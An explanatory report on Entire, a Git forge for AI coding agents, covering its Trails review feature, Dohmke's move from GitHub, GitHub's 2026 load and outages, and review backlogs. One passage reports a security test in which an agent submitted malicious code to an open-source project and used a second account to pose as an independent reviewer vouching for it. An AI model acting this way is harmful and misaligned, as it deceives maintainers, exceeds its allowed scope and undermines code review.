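# Entire's code hosting platform for AI coding agents, and its Trails review feature

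## What Entire launched, and how code hosting works

Entire is an American startup that runs a website for storing and reviewing software code. It is led by Thomas Dohmke, who until 2025 ran GitHub, the dominant site of this kind. Entire opened registration to everyone on 26 October 2026. Bishop (2026) reports in *Former GitHub CEO launches rival platform built for AI coding agents* that the company is pitching its platform as an alternative to GitHub.

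Entire built the platform for teams whose code comes largely from coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and change code over many steps with little supervision. Its most visible difference from GitHub is a feature called Trails, which replaces the pull request (GitHub's page for proposing, discussing and approving a change to a program). On a trail, other AI agents score the change, and Entire says developers can then accept it without reading every line.

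Programmers call a site like this a Git forge. It hosts repositories and adds review, permissions and automated checks. A repository is a project's files together with the full history of changes to them, and Git is the program that keeps that history. Entire's *The Git forge for agents*, the company's home page, lists the parts of the product:

- Code Hosting keeps repositories on servers in several parts of the world, and the customer chooses where.
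- Trails follows a change from its goal to the moment it joins the main version of the code.
- Session Storage saves the record of an agent's work, with its prompts, replies and tool calls, next to the code that came out of it.
- Continuous Memory opens those records to later agents, which can look up why a piece of code is the way it is.
- Agentic Search covers code, past changes and agent sessions in a single query.
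- Continuous Integration links the forge to outside services that build and test the code. At launch there were two, Buildkite and Depot, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Entire öffnet Forge*.
- The Entire CLI, a command-line program on the developer's own machine, captures the agent sessions in the first place.

All of this is still a preview, according to Cornelißen, who cites the German technology site Heise. Entire also called its July release a preview, but that release was much narrower. SiliconANGLE's *Ex-GitHub chief's Entire opens distributed Git network for the AI agent era* (2026) describes a waitlist and a service that only made mirrors, which are synchronized copies of a repository on another server. Agents read from the mirror, while the original code stayed on GitHub. Since October there has been no waitlist, and a repository can be hosted on Entire without an original on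 GitHub. Hosting and Trails are free for now, apart from the cost of AI usage by the reviewing agents, and Cornelißen notes that Entire has not said whether they will stay free after the preview.

### A small change on GitHub

Suppose a company runs a public API, a web address that other companies' programs use to fetch its data. A few of those programs send so many requests that responses slow down for everyone else, so a developer decides to add a rate limit. Each client gets 100 requests a minute, and the server answers the 101st with an error.

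The work starts in Git, which Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, designed in 2005. In *Why Git Needs Help*, Davenport (2026) describes Git as an answer to a problem of humans collaborating over terminal windows. The developer's first command clones the repository, copying it from the server to the developer's machine. The clone holds the current files and, as Simon Willison explains on his weblog, their full change history. A second command creates a branch, a separate line of work where the developer can experiment without changing the main version.

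The developer then writes code to count each client's requests and return the error, along with a test that sends 101 requests and checks that the last one fails. The developer records the result as a commit, a timestamped bundle of changes with an author and a message such as "Limit each client to 100 requests a minute".

Up to this point GitHub has only supplied the copy. Its next role is to receive the push, the command that sends new commits from the developer's machine to the server. The push adds a branch on the server, but the main version of the code and the running service haven't changed yet.

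On the website, the developer now opens a pull request. The steps vary little from forge to forge. In GCC's *Experiment*, the GNU compiler project's instructions for trying out a forge, contributors find their branch in a list, press a button next to it and write a cover letter as the description. A pull request shows the diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code, and colleagues can comment on any line. Before forges, developers emailed their changes to one another. The GCC experiment retains some of that practice through a bot that converts a pull request into a series of emailed patches for the contributor to check.

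Meanwhile, the push has triggered continuous integration (CI), in which a separate machine fetches the branch, builds the program and runs the project's tests, including the new one. The result appears on the pull request. If a test fails, the developer commits a fix and pushes again, which reruns the tests.

Tests catch only what somebody thought to test, so a colleague also reads the diff. The colleague might ask how the code identifies clients. If it uses internet addresses, an office of fifty people sharing one address will use up its hundred requests almost at once, and the developer's test would not catch this. The developer switches to counting by account and pushes again, and the colleague approves. Teams can set GitHub to block a change until the tests pass and someone has approved it. Entire calls such a condition a gate. Once the conditions are met, the developer merges the branch,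 which adds the new commits to the main version. A separate step later installs that version on the company's servers.

### The same change with a coding agent

This time the developer types "add a rate limit to the public API" into an agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and turns to something else. The agent clones the repository, finds the code that handles requests, edits it, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again. It can quickly search old commits for precedents because the clone includes the whole history. When it has finished, it commits and pushes its changes, and it can also open the pull request. Git handles all this the same way it handles a person's work.

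The reviewer now has a harder job. *Agentic Code Review*, an essay on Addy Osmani's website, says review used to keep up because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, but agents now write code faster than the senior engineer can read it. The sample trail on Entire's home page, a rate limit written in a Claude Code session, adds 1,230 lines and deletes 228, which is a lot to review for such a feature. The sample is a marketing illustration, but anyone who has used these agents will find its size believable.

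The colleague also has nobody to ask. A person who chose 100 requests a minute could explain why, but an agent's reason, if there is one, is in the session (the record of that stretch of work), which an ordinary pull request doesn't have to include. Entire's documentation lists what a diff leaves out: the request that started the work, the files the agent inspected, the commands it ran and the decisions it made. *Git with the times* (Dolezal, 2026), an essay that isn't promoting a code hosting platform, makes much the same point. The diff shows the edits, but someone still has to decide whether they meet the goal.

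Entire steps in at nearly every point on this path:

1. Before any code exists, the developer can write the goal down as a trail, and it stays with the work until the merge. A trail can also start later, from an agent's push.
2. The agent clones from an Entire server in a nearby region. The repository there may be the original or a mirror of one on GitHub.
3. During the session, the Entire CLI listens in. Entire (2026), in a blog post on the mechanism, explains that a one-time setup command makes the agent call the CLI whenever a session starts, a prompt arrives or a turn ends. The CLI keeps a temporary record of each event.
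4. At the commit, Git itself calls the CLI, which adds a line to the commit message that points to the saved record. Entire calls this record a checkpoint. Anyone who later wonders about the number 100 can go from the commit to the prompt and the transcript.
5. The push goes to Entire's server, which the company says accepts pushes up to 89 times faster than GitHub's. It sets off the tests at the outside CI service and, on a trail, several review agents, each of which inspects the change independently.
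6. The review agents' scores stand at the top of the trail, with any specific problems they report, which Entire calls findings. Someone has to fix each finding or dismiss it with a reason.
7. The merge waits for whatever gates the team has set for that repository.

Human approval can be one of those gates. The finished trail on Entire's home page lists an approval by a named person first among its satisfied conditions, before the findings and the automated checks. Depending on the team, the approver could be a colleague who has read the code or one who has read only the scores.

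Kelly (2026), in *Former GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke's startup just unveiled a GitHub alternative*, quotes the company's claim that it built the platform on "fundamentally new primitives". Judged against the seven steps, that claim is about half right. Checkpoints and trails have no direct counterpart in the routine on GitHub. But Entire keeps repositories, commits, branches, pushes and merges, and adds its new parts around Git without changing Git's basic operations. Cornelißen reports that a trail can sit on top of an ordinary GitHub pull request when the repository is a mirror.

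Others share Entire's reasoning behind them. InfoQ's *Entire's Git Forge Rethinks Git Collaboration for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the company believes the pull request does not suit agents that generate, review and revise code at high speed. *Rethinking Version Control for an Agentic World*, an essay on the developer blog pepicrft.me, argues more broadly that pull requests, issues, code review and CI all developed around collaboration between humans, and that GitHub and GitLab have been adding AI to those workflows when they should have redesigned them. Dolezal is more cautious about what a new host can do. Faster storage may help if an agent spends its time waiting for files, but a reviewer who cannot tell why the agent changed something needs the session record instead. A team can adopt some of these tools without the others, and changing hosts may not fix what is slowing it down.

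### Why a distributed program has central hosts

Every clone of a Git repository contains the whole history, so no copy is technically the master. Two developers can exchange commits directly, and if a server is destroyed, any recent clone can replace the repository it held. Torvalds intended Git to work this way, and said in a 2007 talk, "If you're not distributed, you're not worth using." Dohmke quoted that line when Entire announced its network in July 2026.

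In practice, most teams treat the copy on one server as the official version, and very often that server is GitHub's. GeekWire's *Former GitHub CEO's startup Entire unveils its answer* notes the oddity that the dominant platform for sharing code, which Microsoft bought for $7.5 billion in 2018, rests on a program that needs no central server. Anirudh (2026), in *The federated code forge*, describes the arrangement as convenience in exchange for centralisation. He writes for Tangled, a rival forge, and argues that the exchange has gone badly, but his description seems fair, since a team needs to agree on which version is current and a shared server settles that.

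Code hosting began as a convenience, but hosts have since become harder to leave. *Git Forges Are Critical Infrastructure Now* points out that a few commands will copy a repository to another host, but its issues, pull requests, review history and CI setup are much harder to move. Maganti (2026) argues in *GitHub has alternatives, but no replacement* that remarkably few of the many places that can host a repository can also host an open-source community, because GitHub gives projects a shared pool of identities, habits and ways of being found. He was writing after Codeberg, a mission-driven host, decided to prohibit projects that consist mostly of AI-written code, which many developers saw as the loss of one of the few plausible alternatives to GitHub. Entire is courting the projects that Codeberg turned away, but accepting their code does not give them the kind of community Maganti describes.

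Dohmke also argues that agents put so much load on a single central server that users run into rate limits, delays and outages. During an outage, developers can still commit locally, but they can't push to the shared repository or merge pull requests. In response, Entire keeps copies of a repository in several regions so that agents can read from a nearby one. For mirrored projects, it also offers branches hosted on Entire, and says developers and agents can keep pushing to them while GitHub is down.

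Git is distributed in the sense that a repository can have many copies, and also in the sense that those copies can have many owners, since anybody can run a server. Entire has so far delivered only the first. Its customers can keep copies in several regions, choosing a main one and any additional ones from the company's list. In the July announcement, Dohmke promised a network that would soon be "fully decentralized and open-sourced". Tangled's users can already run the Git hosting, the CI machines or the whole forge on their own servers and still collaborate with everyone else on the network.

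## From GitHub's chief executive to founder of a rival

Dohmke ran GitHub, the dominant central code host, for almost four years, and before that he helped Microsoft buy it. He grew up in Germany, started programming in the late 1980s on a Robotron KC 87, an East German home computer, and discovered Linux as a student in Berlin. In a letter to staff that GitHub (2021) published, he recalls working on insurance software, control systems for cars and mobile apps. His work on apps led him to found his first company, HockeyApp, in 2011, to solve problems that iPhone and Android developers kept running into.

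Microsoft announced in 2014 that it was buying HockeyApp, and Dohmke moved with his family to the United States. S. Somasegar, who then ran Microsoft's developer division, led the purchase. He later worked at Madrona, a venture capital firm in Seattle, and GeekWire reports that before his death he helped lead its investment in Entire.

At Microsoft, Dohmke built tools for mobile developers, and in 2018 he and Nat Friedman led the company's acquisition of GitHub. Friedman became GitHub's chief executive, and Dohmke joined him there and took on several special projects, including making private repositories free and buying npm, the main distribution service for JavaScript packages. Dohmke had become chief product officer by the time Friedman left, and he succeeded him as chief executive on 15 November 2021. He told staff that GitHub would "continue to operate independently as a community, platform,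 and business".

His tenure largely coincided with the growth of Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, which went on sale in 2022. At first it completed lines of code as developers typed. By August 2025 it had more than 20 million users and could also discuss code, review changes and work through tasks as an agent on GitHub itself.

Copilot's earnings are harder to establish. Sequoia Capital's *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke on Building Copilot*, a podcast episode from his time as chief executive, credits the product with more than 40 percent of GitHub's revenue growth. Felicis' *Entire, the world’s next developer platform* puts GitHub's total annual revenue under Dohmke at over $2 billion. Madrona's *The AI Era’s Developer Platform* says that Copilot alone grew into "a multi-billion dollar business" under him. If that means annual revenue, it doesn't fit well with the Felicis figure. Felicis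 and Madrona both own part of Entire, which gives them a strong incentive to promote its founder.

### The resignation, and GitHub without a chief executive

Dohmke announced his resignation on 11 August 2025 in a farewell letter that GitHub published, saying he wanted to be a founder again and would stay "through the end of 2025" to help with the transition. PPC Land's *GitHub loses independence as Microsoft absorbs developer platform into CoreAI* confirms that the transition period ended with the year, so he left in December. News reports date his departure differently. Axios' *Former GitHub CEO launches AI coding startup* (2026) says he stepped down in August 2025, while The Stack ends his term in September. He may have handed over the title in September, but he gives no such date in the letter.

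Microsoft did not appoint a successor. According to internal memos cited in Axios' *GitHub CEO to step down* (2025), Jay Parikh, the head of Microsoft's CoreAI division, divided up the oversight of GitHub. Julia Liuson, who ran the developer division, took revenue, engineering and support. GitHub's chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, would report to Asha Sharma, a vice president for Microsoft's AI platform.

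PPC Land treats this as the end of the independence that Microsoft promised GitHub in 2018. Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, complained in January 2026 that Microsoft had left GitHub without a chief executive just when GitHub needed to reinvent itself, and said a startup now had an opening to challenge it. Less than four weeks later, Entire named Orosz as one of its investors.

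The reorganisation changed less than those comments imply. Dohmke already reported to Liuson, and she to Parikh (SiliconANGLE, 2025), so GitHub was well inside Microsoft's hierarchy before he resigned. After he left, no one person was responsible for all of GitHub. More than a year later, its senior people still had divided jobs. Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, also led developer marketing across Microsoft by the time Foley (2026) interviewed him in *Microsoft 2.5*.

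### Sixty million dollars for fifteen people

Dohmke introduced Entire on 10 February 2026 and announced $60 million in seed funding. A seed round is usually the first large sum a startup raises from outside investors, who receive shares in return. At that stage a company may have no revenue and barely a product, so investors base their decision mostly on the founders and their idea. Entire had 15 employees and released its first product the same day.

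The round valued the company at $300 million, or $20 million per employee. If the valuation includes the new money, as valuations often do, the investors bought about a fifth of Entire. Bloomberg Law's *Former GitHub CEO’s New Company Aims to Sync AI, Human Coders* (2026) reported the same funding amount and valuation.

Felicis, a Californian venture capital firm, led the round. Madrona, Basis Set and Microsoft's venture fund, M12, also took part. Entire's *Former GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke raises $60 million seed round* (2026) lists four more firms and several individuals, including Yahoo's co-founder Jerry Yang, Garry Tan of the startup programme Y Combinator and Olivier Pomel, who runs the monitoring company Datadog.

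In that press release, Aydin Senkut, the founder of Felicis, calls the round the largest seed investment in the history of developer tools. Madrona and Entire have both repeated the claim. It is plausible, given that Tangled, the rival forge, raised $4.5 million in its seed round three weeks later. But the record covers only developer tools, and the claim comes from Entire and its investors.

Dohmke's reputation probably explains much of the round's size. Madrona's partners had known him for more than a decade, and Felicis wrote that nobody was better equipped to build the next developer platform. Tim Porter, a managing director at Madrona, gave GeekWire a more commercial reason, that Entire works alongside the big coding agents and doesn't have to beat them.

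M12's investment is odder because it gives Microsoft a stake in a company that now wants GitHub's customers. In July, GeekWire took the investment as a sign that the two companies were cooperating, but it could equally be a cheap hedge. Michelle Gonzalez, the head of M12, said only that Entire was designing a new platform from the ground up.

Dohmke's co-founder is Cole Driver, a former deputy chief of staff at GitHub. Other early employees came from GitHub and Atlassian, which makes project-management software. In February Entire said it would grow to more than 30 engineers "and hundreds of agents". By July it had over 40 people in nine countries, all working remotely, and was aiming for 60 by the end of the year.

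### The plan and the three releases

Dohmke (2026), in *Hello Entire World*, the post that launched the company, laid out a platform in three layers:

1. A database compatible with Git would hold the code together with the intentions, constraints and reasoning behind it.
2. A "semantic reasoning layer" would let many agents draw on that material to coordinate their work, so that one agent could pick up where another had stopped.
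3. A new development process, with an interface to match, would replace the issues and pull requests that people designed for working with other people.

Entire has built toward this in three releases, all in 2026.

| Date | Release | What it added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 February | Entire CLI | An open-source tool that records agent sessions and links them to commits |
| 8 July | Distributed Git network | Mirrors of GitHub repositories in the US, the EU and Australia, for developers on a waitlist |
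| 26 October | The full forge | Repositories with no original on GitHub, and Trails, with registration open to all |

The February tool worked with two agents, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. By July, according to Entire, it worked with every major agent. The July release also added search and other smaller features that contributed to the later forge. Entire Blame traces a line of code back to the prompt behind it. Entire Review sends a branch to several agents at once for comment, an early form of what happens on a trail.

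Entire has kept to its schedule so far. In February it promised a platform launch before the end of the year, and in July it promised repositories of its own "in the coming months". It delivered both with its October release. Two days later it added a UK region for customers who want their code stored there, according to Cornelißen.

The middle layer is the furthest from what Dohmke described, which was a shared memory that agents would use to hand work to one another and avoid collisions. So far it only offers a way to look up old sessions, which Cornelißen says an agent can also use to find out what broke the last time somebody changed the code. That is useful, but it is more like an archive than a way for agents to coordinate.

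### From complement to alternative

Entire's account of its relation to GitHub changed over the same nine months, though less than the headlines did. At the February launch, Dohmke said he was not competing with the makers of coding agents. "We are not training models or building agents, we are integrating with them," he told Axios. But in the same interview he said that every developer and agent would be able to host code on Entire, and hosting code is GitHub's business. Madrona was blunter in a blog post quoted by GeekWire. It said GitHub was "quickly becoming a legacy platform" and that Entire's goal was "not only to supersede GitHub, but to superset it", meaning to do everything GitHub does and more.

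The milder description dates from July, when GeekWire wrote that Entire was not positioning itself as a direct competitor to GitHub, and The Stack wrote that the new network was not an alternative. Both were right about the product, which was still only a mirror, though GeekWire also reported that the company's long-term ambitions were much bigger. *Decentralized Git Hosting Network*, an article on the site it-daily, paid less attention to the distinction and presented Entire as a new hosting platform from a man with a better approach than GitHub's.

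In a July press release, Entire claimed speeds up to 25 times those of "competitors such as Cursor Origin", the Git hosting service from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. But the same week, Porter told GeekWire that Cursor was among the companies Entire complements. The distinction Dohmke drew in February between agents and the platforms that host their work was no longer clear, since a company could sell both.

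By October the company was calling itself an alternative to GitHub, and Kelly said the forge offered the same basic features as GitHub, with additions for AI. Entire's home page now has a speed chart with GitHub in last place, an instruction to "Replace the PR with Trails" and, above the list of features, the slogan "Join the rebels". The company still offers the mirrors but no longer presents them first.

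The simplest explanation is that Entire described what it had to sell at each point. Its investors wrote about an ambition to replace GitHub from the start, but the product didn't match that ambition until October. Entire may also have avoided announcing a rivalry early out of tact, since a mirroring service depends on GitHub letting it copy repositories.

### Dohmke's reasons and his interest in them

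Dohmke told Axios that developers would soon stop looking at code because "agents will write way more than humans can review". Holmes reports the same prediction in *GitHub’s Ex-CEO Bets On a Future* and gives the example of Peter Steinberger, the creator of the AI agent OpenClaw, who says he doesn't look at much of the AI-written code that goes into it. Dohmke's favourite comparison is with car makers, who gave up craft production for the moving assembly line. He thinks GitHub's whole way of working belongs to the craft era and "cannot be retrofitted for what's ahead".

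The rest of his case is that agents strain central servers. Dohmke (2026), in *How Version Control Will Evolve for the Agent Boom*, accepts that Git itself will last another twenty years, but says central hosting "was sustainable until agents came along". In that post, dated 6 July, he also calls session logs the most important artifact in software development, but the press release two days later ranks them second. Neither ranking seems to be based on anything measurable.

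Entire sells a remedy for each of these problems, so Dohmke earns money if developers believe him. Porter told GeekWire that the company plans paid tiers after the preview. Dohmke also has a smaller stake in another GitHub alternative. SiliconANGLE's *Tangled announces $4.5M round to build GitHub alternative* (2026) lists him among Tangled's investors, so he could profit from developers leaving GitHub even if some of them went to another forge.

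His earlier praise of GitHub is also awkward for him. In his farewell letter, he wrote that "GitHub has never been stronger than it is today". He already expected billions of AI agents, and he said the path to them would prove to have begun with GitHub. Six months later, in *Hello Entire World*, he wrote that the system was cracking. His forecast about agents had hardly changed, but his employer and his opinion of GitHub both had.

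Some of that is only the politeness of a farewell letter. He can also fairly reply that coding agents improved very quickly that winter, and he cites new releases from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor as evidence. After running GitHub for almost four years, he presumably knows its weaknesses.

The best support for Dohmke's argument comes from GitHub. Daigle, who had no reason to help Entire's marketing, told Foley in October that GitHub was working through capacity problems and outages. But he also said it was about 60 percent of the way through a move to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. If the extra capacity there ends the outages, GitHub will have handled the load from agents without giving up central hosting, and Dohmke's case will have to rest on review.

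## How coding agents overload code hosts and reviewers

Because of coding agents, GitHub's servers handle far more operations than they did a year ago, and developers have far more changes to read. Unread changes can pile up even when a team's host is fast, and a team that reviews quickly can still lose a day whenever its host goes down.

### GitHub's load in 2026

GitHub published three sets of monthly figures during the year:

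| Published | Commits a month | Merged pull requests a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | 1.4 billion | 90 million |
| August | 2.9 billion | about 130 million |
| October | 7.38 billion | 220 million |

Vlad Fedorov, GitHub's chief technology officer, gave the April figures in an update discussed in *Ninety million pull requests* (2026), and the August figures in GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026). The September figure of 7.38 billion commits comes from *Building Git infrastructure for agent-scale development* by Celenza (2026), a GitHub engineer. Willison reported the 220 million merges from a slide at GitHub's conference.

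The commit figures almost certainly don't all count the same thing. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) gives a total of 34.3 billion commits for the year to 30 September, taken from GitHub's annual activity report, *Octoverse* (2026). If the monthly figures counted the same thing as that total, and commits never fell from one month to the next, October to July would account for at most 18.5 billion commits and September for 7.4 billion. August would then need at least 8.4 billion, but that would mean commits fell in September.

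GitHub's totals for 2025 vary even more. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* gives 986 million commits. *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (Xu, Zamora and colleagues, 2026) gives close to 5 billion, counting only public projects and leaving out some automated activity. The new Octoverse report gives 12.9 billion for the year to September 2025.

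So the table doesn't show that commits grew fivefold in five months. Counts of merged pull requests are a better guide, because their three figures fit the Octoverse total of 1.3 billion for the year. Merged pull requests rose almost two and a half times between April and September.

GitHub's spending also suggests that the growth is real and not just the result of a change in how it counts commits. In October 2025 it started a plan to expand its capacity tenfold, and by February, Dolezal reports, it had decided to design for thirty times. According to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*, GitHub added 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage this year.

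### Why agents are harder on a server than people

A person usually copies the latest code, works alone for a while and pushes the result in one batch. The developer who added a rate limit by hand pushed about three times. Iaso (2026), in *Cutting objgit's RAM usage*, contrasts this with agents, which push and pull at unpredictable moments throughout their work. Iaso's employer, the storage company Tigris, is building its own Git server, but GitHub's engineers describe the same pattern. Smith (2026), in *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up*, quotes Celenza: "An agent in a tight loop commits or checkpoints after nearly every action."

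One developer can also run many agents at once, each with its own copy of the repository. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), which tracks agents' public pull requests, reports that weekend volume is only 2.1 percent below the weekday level.

After each push, CI machines fetch the new code to test it and security scanners fetch it to inspect it, so a single push can lead to thousands of reads. GitHub's servers handled 473.3 billion Git operations in August, up from 218.2 billion in September 2025.

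Much of this load falls on a few repositories. Three quarters of the repositories on GitHub's chart for August received fewer than 100 requests each that month. The busiest received about a billion, or roughly 370 a second. Adding servers for other repositories doesn't reduce the load on that one. Its agents may also all be merging into the same main branch, and the server has to put those merges in order.

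Pushes are especially demanding for GitHub's current storage system, which keeps five full copies of each repository and doesn't complete a push until the slowest copy has it. Adding copies would let more agents read at once, but each one would slow down pushes. Smith reports that pushes grew 4.9 times in a year, while Git operations as a whole roughly doubled. GitHub is replacing this storage system.

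Dohmke is therefore right that agents strain a host built for people. But Entire faces the same trade-off as GitHub, because it keeps copies of a repository in several regions, and any host with several copies has to decide how many must agree before it accepts a push.

### The August outages

Much of GitHub failed for nearly eight hours on 17 August. Traffic reached a new peak, and a component in one data centre that passes requests between services hit its limit. It should have scaled up automatically, but the scaling rule monitored the service next to it instead, according to GitHub's explanation, quoted in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Hochstein, 2026). Four of the machines that distribute incoming traffic then ran out of capacity, and logins began to fail across the site. CyberInsider reports that at the worst point, about 20 percent of web and API requests and about half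 of some downloads failed.

Most services came back within three hours, after engineers stopped the traffic software on the four machines. Copilot took more than four hours longer. A bug made Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, repeat failed requests for access tokens, and traffic to the service that issues them rose from at most 9,000 requests a second to as many as 100,000. GitHub had to block the requests and then gradually allow them again.

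That was one of five incidents in August. GitHub (2026) gives a cause for each in its monthly availability report:

| Date | Length | What failed | Cause, according to GitHub |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 August | 10 h 42 min | Actions, GitHub's CI service | A routine software update briefly reduced capacity that was already nearly full |
| 17 August | 7 h 35 min | Logins, and many services that need them | A traffic peak, and a component that didn't scale up |
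| 20 August | 9 h 54 min | Status updates for Copilot's cloud agent | An outage at a database provider |
| 26 August | 2 h 50 min | Actions | A burst of events hit a database close to its limit |
| 27 August | 2 h 8 min | One AI model offered in Copilot | Trouble at the company that runs the model |

Three of the five were capacity failures, but GitHub doesn't name agents as the cause of any of them. The connection is indirect, through growth in activity, which Fedorov attributed to agents in April. In August he said growth explained the pressure on GitHub's systems but did not excuse the outages. That seems about right, since agents probably supplied much of the load, but GitHub had set the scaling rule wrongly and the retry bug was in Microsoft's editor.

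Fedorov also wrote that no "code or configuration change" caused the outages of 6 and 17 August. This can still be consistent with a badly set scaling rule if the mistake was old and did no harm until traffic grew.

GitHub presents its move to Azure as part of the solution, because its older data centres had no power left for more machines, and it blamed none of the five incidents on the move. Azure carried 58 percent of GitHub's load by 20 August, up from 12 percent in May. *The bridge to agent-scale Git infrastructure* (White and Dye, 2026) reports that GitHub had copied nearly every repository to Azure by October.

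Some failures have nothing to do with load. On 23 April a defect in GitHub's merge queue, which combines approved changes in order, silently undid earlier work on the main branches of some projects. GitHub took three and a half hours to notice, and did so only because customers complained.

Dohmke expects central hosting to bring rate limits as well as outages. GitHub held back incoming work during all three capacity failures, but only as an emergency measure. Its better-known limits this year were on Copilot. In April it tightened usage limits and paused new individual subscriptions because long agent sessions used far more computing power than the plans allowed for. Those limits restrict the use of AI models, so moving a repository to another host wouldn't lift them.

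The outages don't show that central hosting has failed, either. *GitHub Outage* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Alejandro Forero Cuervo, an engineer who wrote about how Google handles overload. He thinks GitHub drew the wrong lesson by blaming a shortage of capacity, since every system has a limit. A well-built system rejects the least important requests at that limit and stops one customer's excess requests from affecting other customers. GitHub's report on 26 August supports him. GitHub had no automatic way to reduce the load on the database, so engineers did it by hand and at first let too much through. GitHub is now adding an automatic mechanism.

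Entire's remedy also doesn't fit these failures well. It makes extra copies of repositories, but the August failures were mostly in logins, CI and databases. A mirror could have kept code readable on 17 August, but it couldn't have started a test run on GitHub Actions on the 6th or the 26th. A team that used an outside CI service might have carried on.

### How many changes arrive for review

The Octoverse report states that agents wrote the first draft of 17 percent of pull requests on GitHub in March and more than 40 percent in September. Agents drafted 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. GitHub says activity picked up around June, when models and agent tools improved, but it doesn't attribute the increase to any one factor.

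GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so it calls the share a minimum. Its figures imply about 90 million pull requests without a detected agent in March and up to 165 million in September. Developers are unlikely to have nearly doubled their output by hand in six months, so GitHub probably missed agents' involvement in many of these pull requests.

Outside estimates are lower and less steady. Amplifying, which tracks a sample of public pull requests, put the agents' share at 32.5 percent in late September and 21 percent at the end of October. The drop probably comes more from the sampling than from developers abandoning agents. GitHub's totals also generally include private repositories, which outsiders can't see.

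The share is much smaller in the open-source packages that other software depends on most. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 repositories behind such packages. The proportion of commits with declared AI involvement rose from 0.48 percent in August 2025 to 5.32 percent in July 2026. Some contributors don't declare AI use, and the study counts commits rather than pull requests, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most agent-written changes go to other repositories.

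Pull requests started by agents are also more likely to touch more than one file. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that 87 percent of them do, compared with 79 percent of the rest. This gives reviewers somewhat more to check, but the difference is small compared with the growth in the number of pull requests.

### Whether anyone reads them

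Some pull requests from agents don't add to anyone else's review queue. Willison says most changes to his own projects now arrive as pull requests that Claude Code or Codex opened for him. He uses them to group commits and record decisions, then merges them. In such a project, the person who asked for the change is also its only possible reviewer.

Amplifying (2026) found no human reviewer for 54.5 percent of 268 agent pull requests merged in July and August. All 268 were in larger projects, meaning repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark). The sample is small, and a colleague may have read some of the changes without leaving a trace on GitHub.

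GitHub's totals support this. If 110 million was more than 40 percent of September's pull requests, developers and agents opened fewer than 275 million. At 220 million merges a month, roughly four out of five pull requests are merged. If reviewers were holding up most of this work, merges would lag well behind new pull requests. It seems more likely that many changes are merged with little or no review, so unread code may be a more common problem than delay. For teams that work this way, Trails would add a check they don't currently have but wouldn't save time.

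These counts don't measure how long a change waits or how many hours reviewers spend on it. The evidence that reviewers are overloaded is mostly testimony, and the most vivid comes from open-source maintainers, who have to deal with changes they never requested. Hiller (2026) reports in *GitHub's 36M New Developers in 2025 Signals Open Source Growing Pains Ahead* that GitHub's own analysts saw a widening gap between the numbers of contributors and maintainers, which low-quality AI submissions made worse.

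Jazzband, a group that shared the upkeep of Python projects and let every member push code, announced its closure in March. Jannis Leidel, who wrote the announcement, blamed the flood of AI-generated pull requests and said only one in ten met project standards. He also pointed to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, which stopped paying for reports of security flaws after fewer than 5 percent proved genuine. GitHub responded in part by letting projects turn off pull requests.

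Maintainers also have to watch for agents that try to deceive them. In July the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access during a security test. One agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, sent malicious code to an open-source project that it apparently mistook for part of the test. It then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the change. The attempt failed, and one person had publicly warned that the pull request contained malware.

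Maintainers can't control how many strangers' agents send them work, whereas a company's own developers start its agents and could, in principle, start fewer. Entire pitches mainly to company teams, whose backlog depends partly on how much code they choose to produce.

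## How a Trail takes a change from goal to merge

A pull request page lists everything that happens to a change in chronological order, from the description and first push to every comment, reply and test result. When one agent writes the change and other agents review it, they answer each other on that page. According to Cornelißen's summary of his launch post, Dohmke objects to pull requests because this timeline becomes a log that only agents read, with nothing useful for the person deciding whether to merge.

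This could happen quickly. For example, if three review agents each leave five comments on the first push and the coding agent replies to all of them, the page has 30 entries. If each round of fixes attracts as many comments and replies as the original code did, the page has 120 entries after four rounds of review, and one of them may describe a security hole that is still open.

Entire's own developers seem to have dealt with comments from other companies' review agents while building a replacement for the pull request. The list of changes that Entire (2026) published on 18 June with a test version of its command-line program includes an edit that addresses review comments from Copilot and Cursor.

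A timeline doesn't have to get crowded, though. GitHub marks a comment as outdated when the code under it changes, and collapses resolved conversations. Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering and protecting websites, went further with its internal review system. Up to seven specialised AI reviewers examine a change for issues in areas such as security, performance and documentation. A coordinating agent then removes duplicates, judges how serious each problem is and posts one structured comment. Cloudflare has used this system on tens of thousands of ordinary merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests).

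Much of the problem Dohmke describes therefore comes from how review agents report their findings, which a team can fix without giving up the pull request. His argument is stronger for teams that use review agents from several companies, because nothing coordinates those agents by default.

### Opening a trail

Entire's glossary defines a trail as a unit of work that runs "from one intent to shipped code". A trail opens with either a written goal or an agent's push. It groups the goal, the checkpoints Entire saves along the way, a summary and a report. Teams are supposed to review these instead of the raw diff.

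How the trail starts probably matters. If the developer wrote the goal first, reviewers can compare the code with a goal that predates it. If an agent's push opened the trail, the goal has to come from somewhere else, perhaps the prompt in the saved session or the agent's own description of its work. The agent's description is a poor basis for review because an agent that misunderstood the request may still describe its work accurately, and the code will then match the description without doing what was requested.

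### What happens on each push

Every push starts several review jobs, which Entire's documentation calls runners. Each runner starts an AI coding agent, either Claude Code or Codex, on an isolated cloud machine and gives it instructions for inspecting the branch. The product reviewing the code may therefore also have written it. The agents work independently. Each returns a score with its reasons, and they also report findings.

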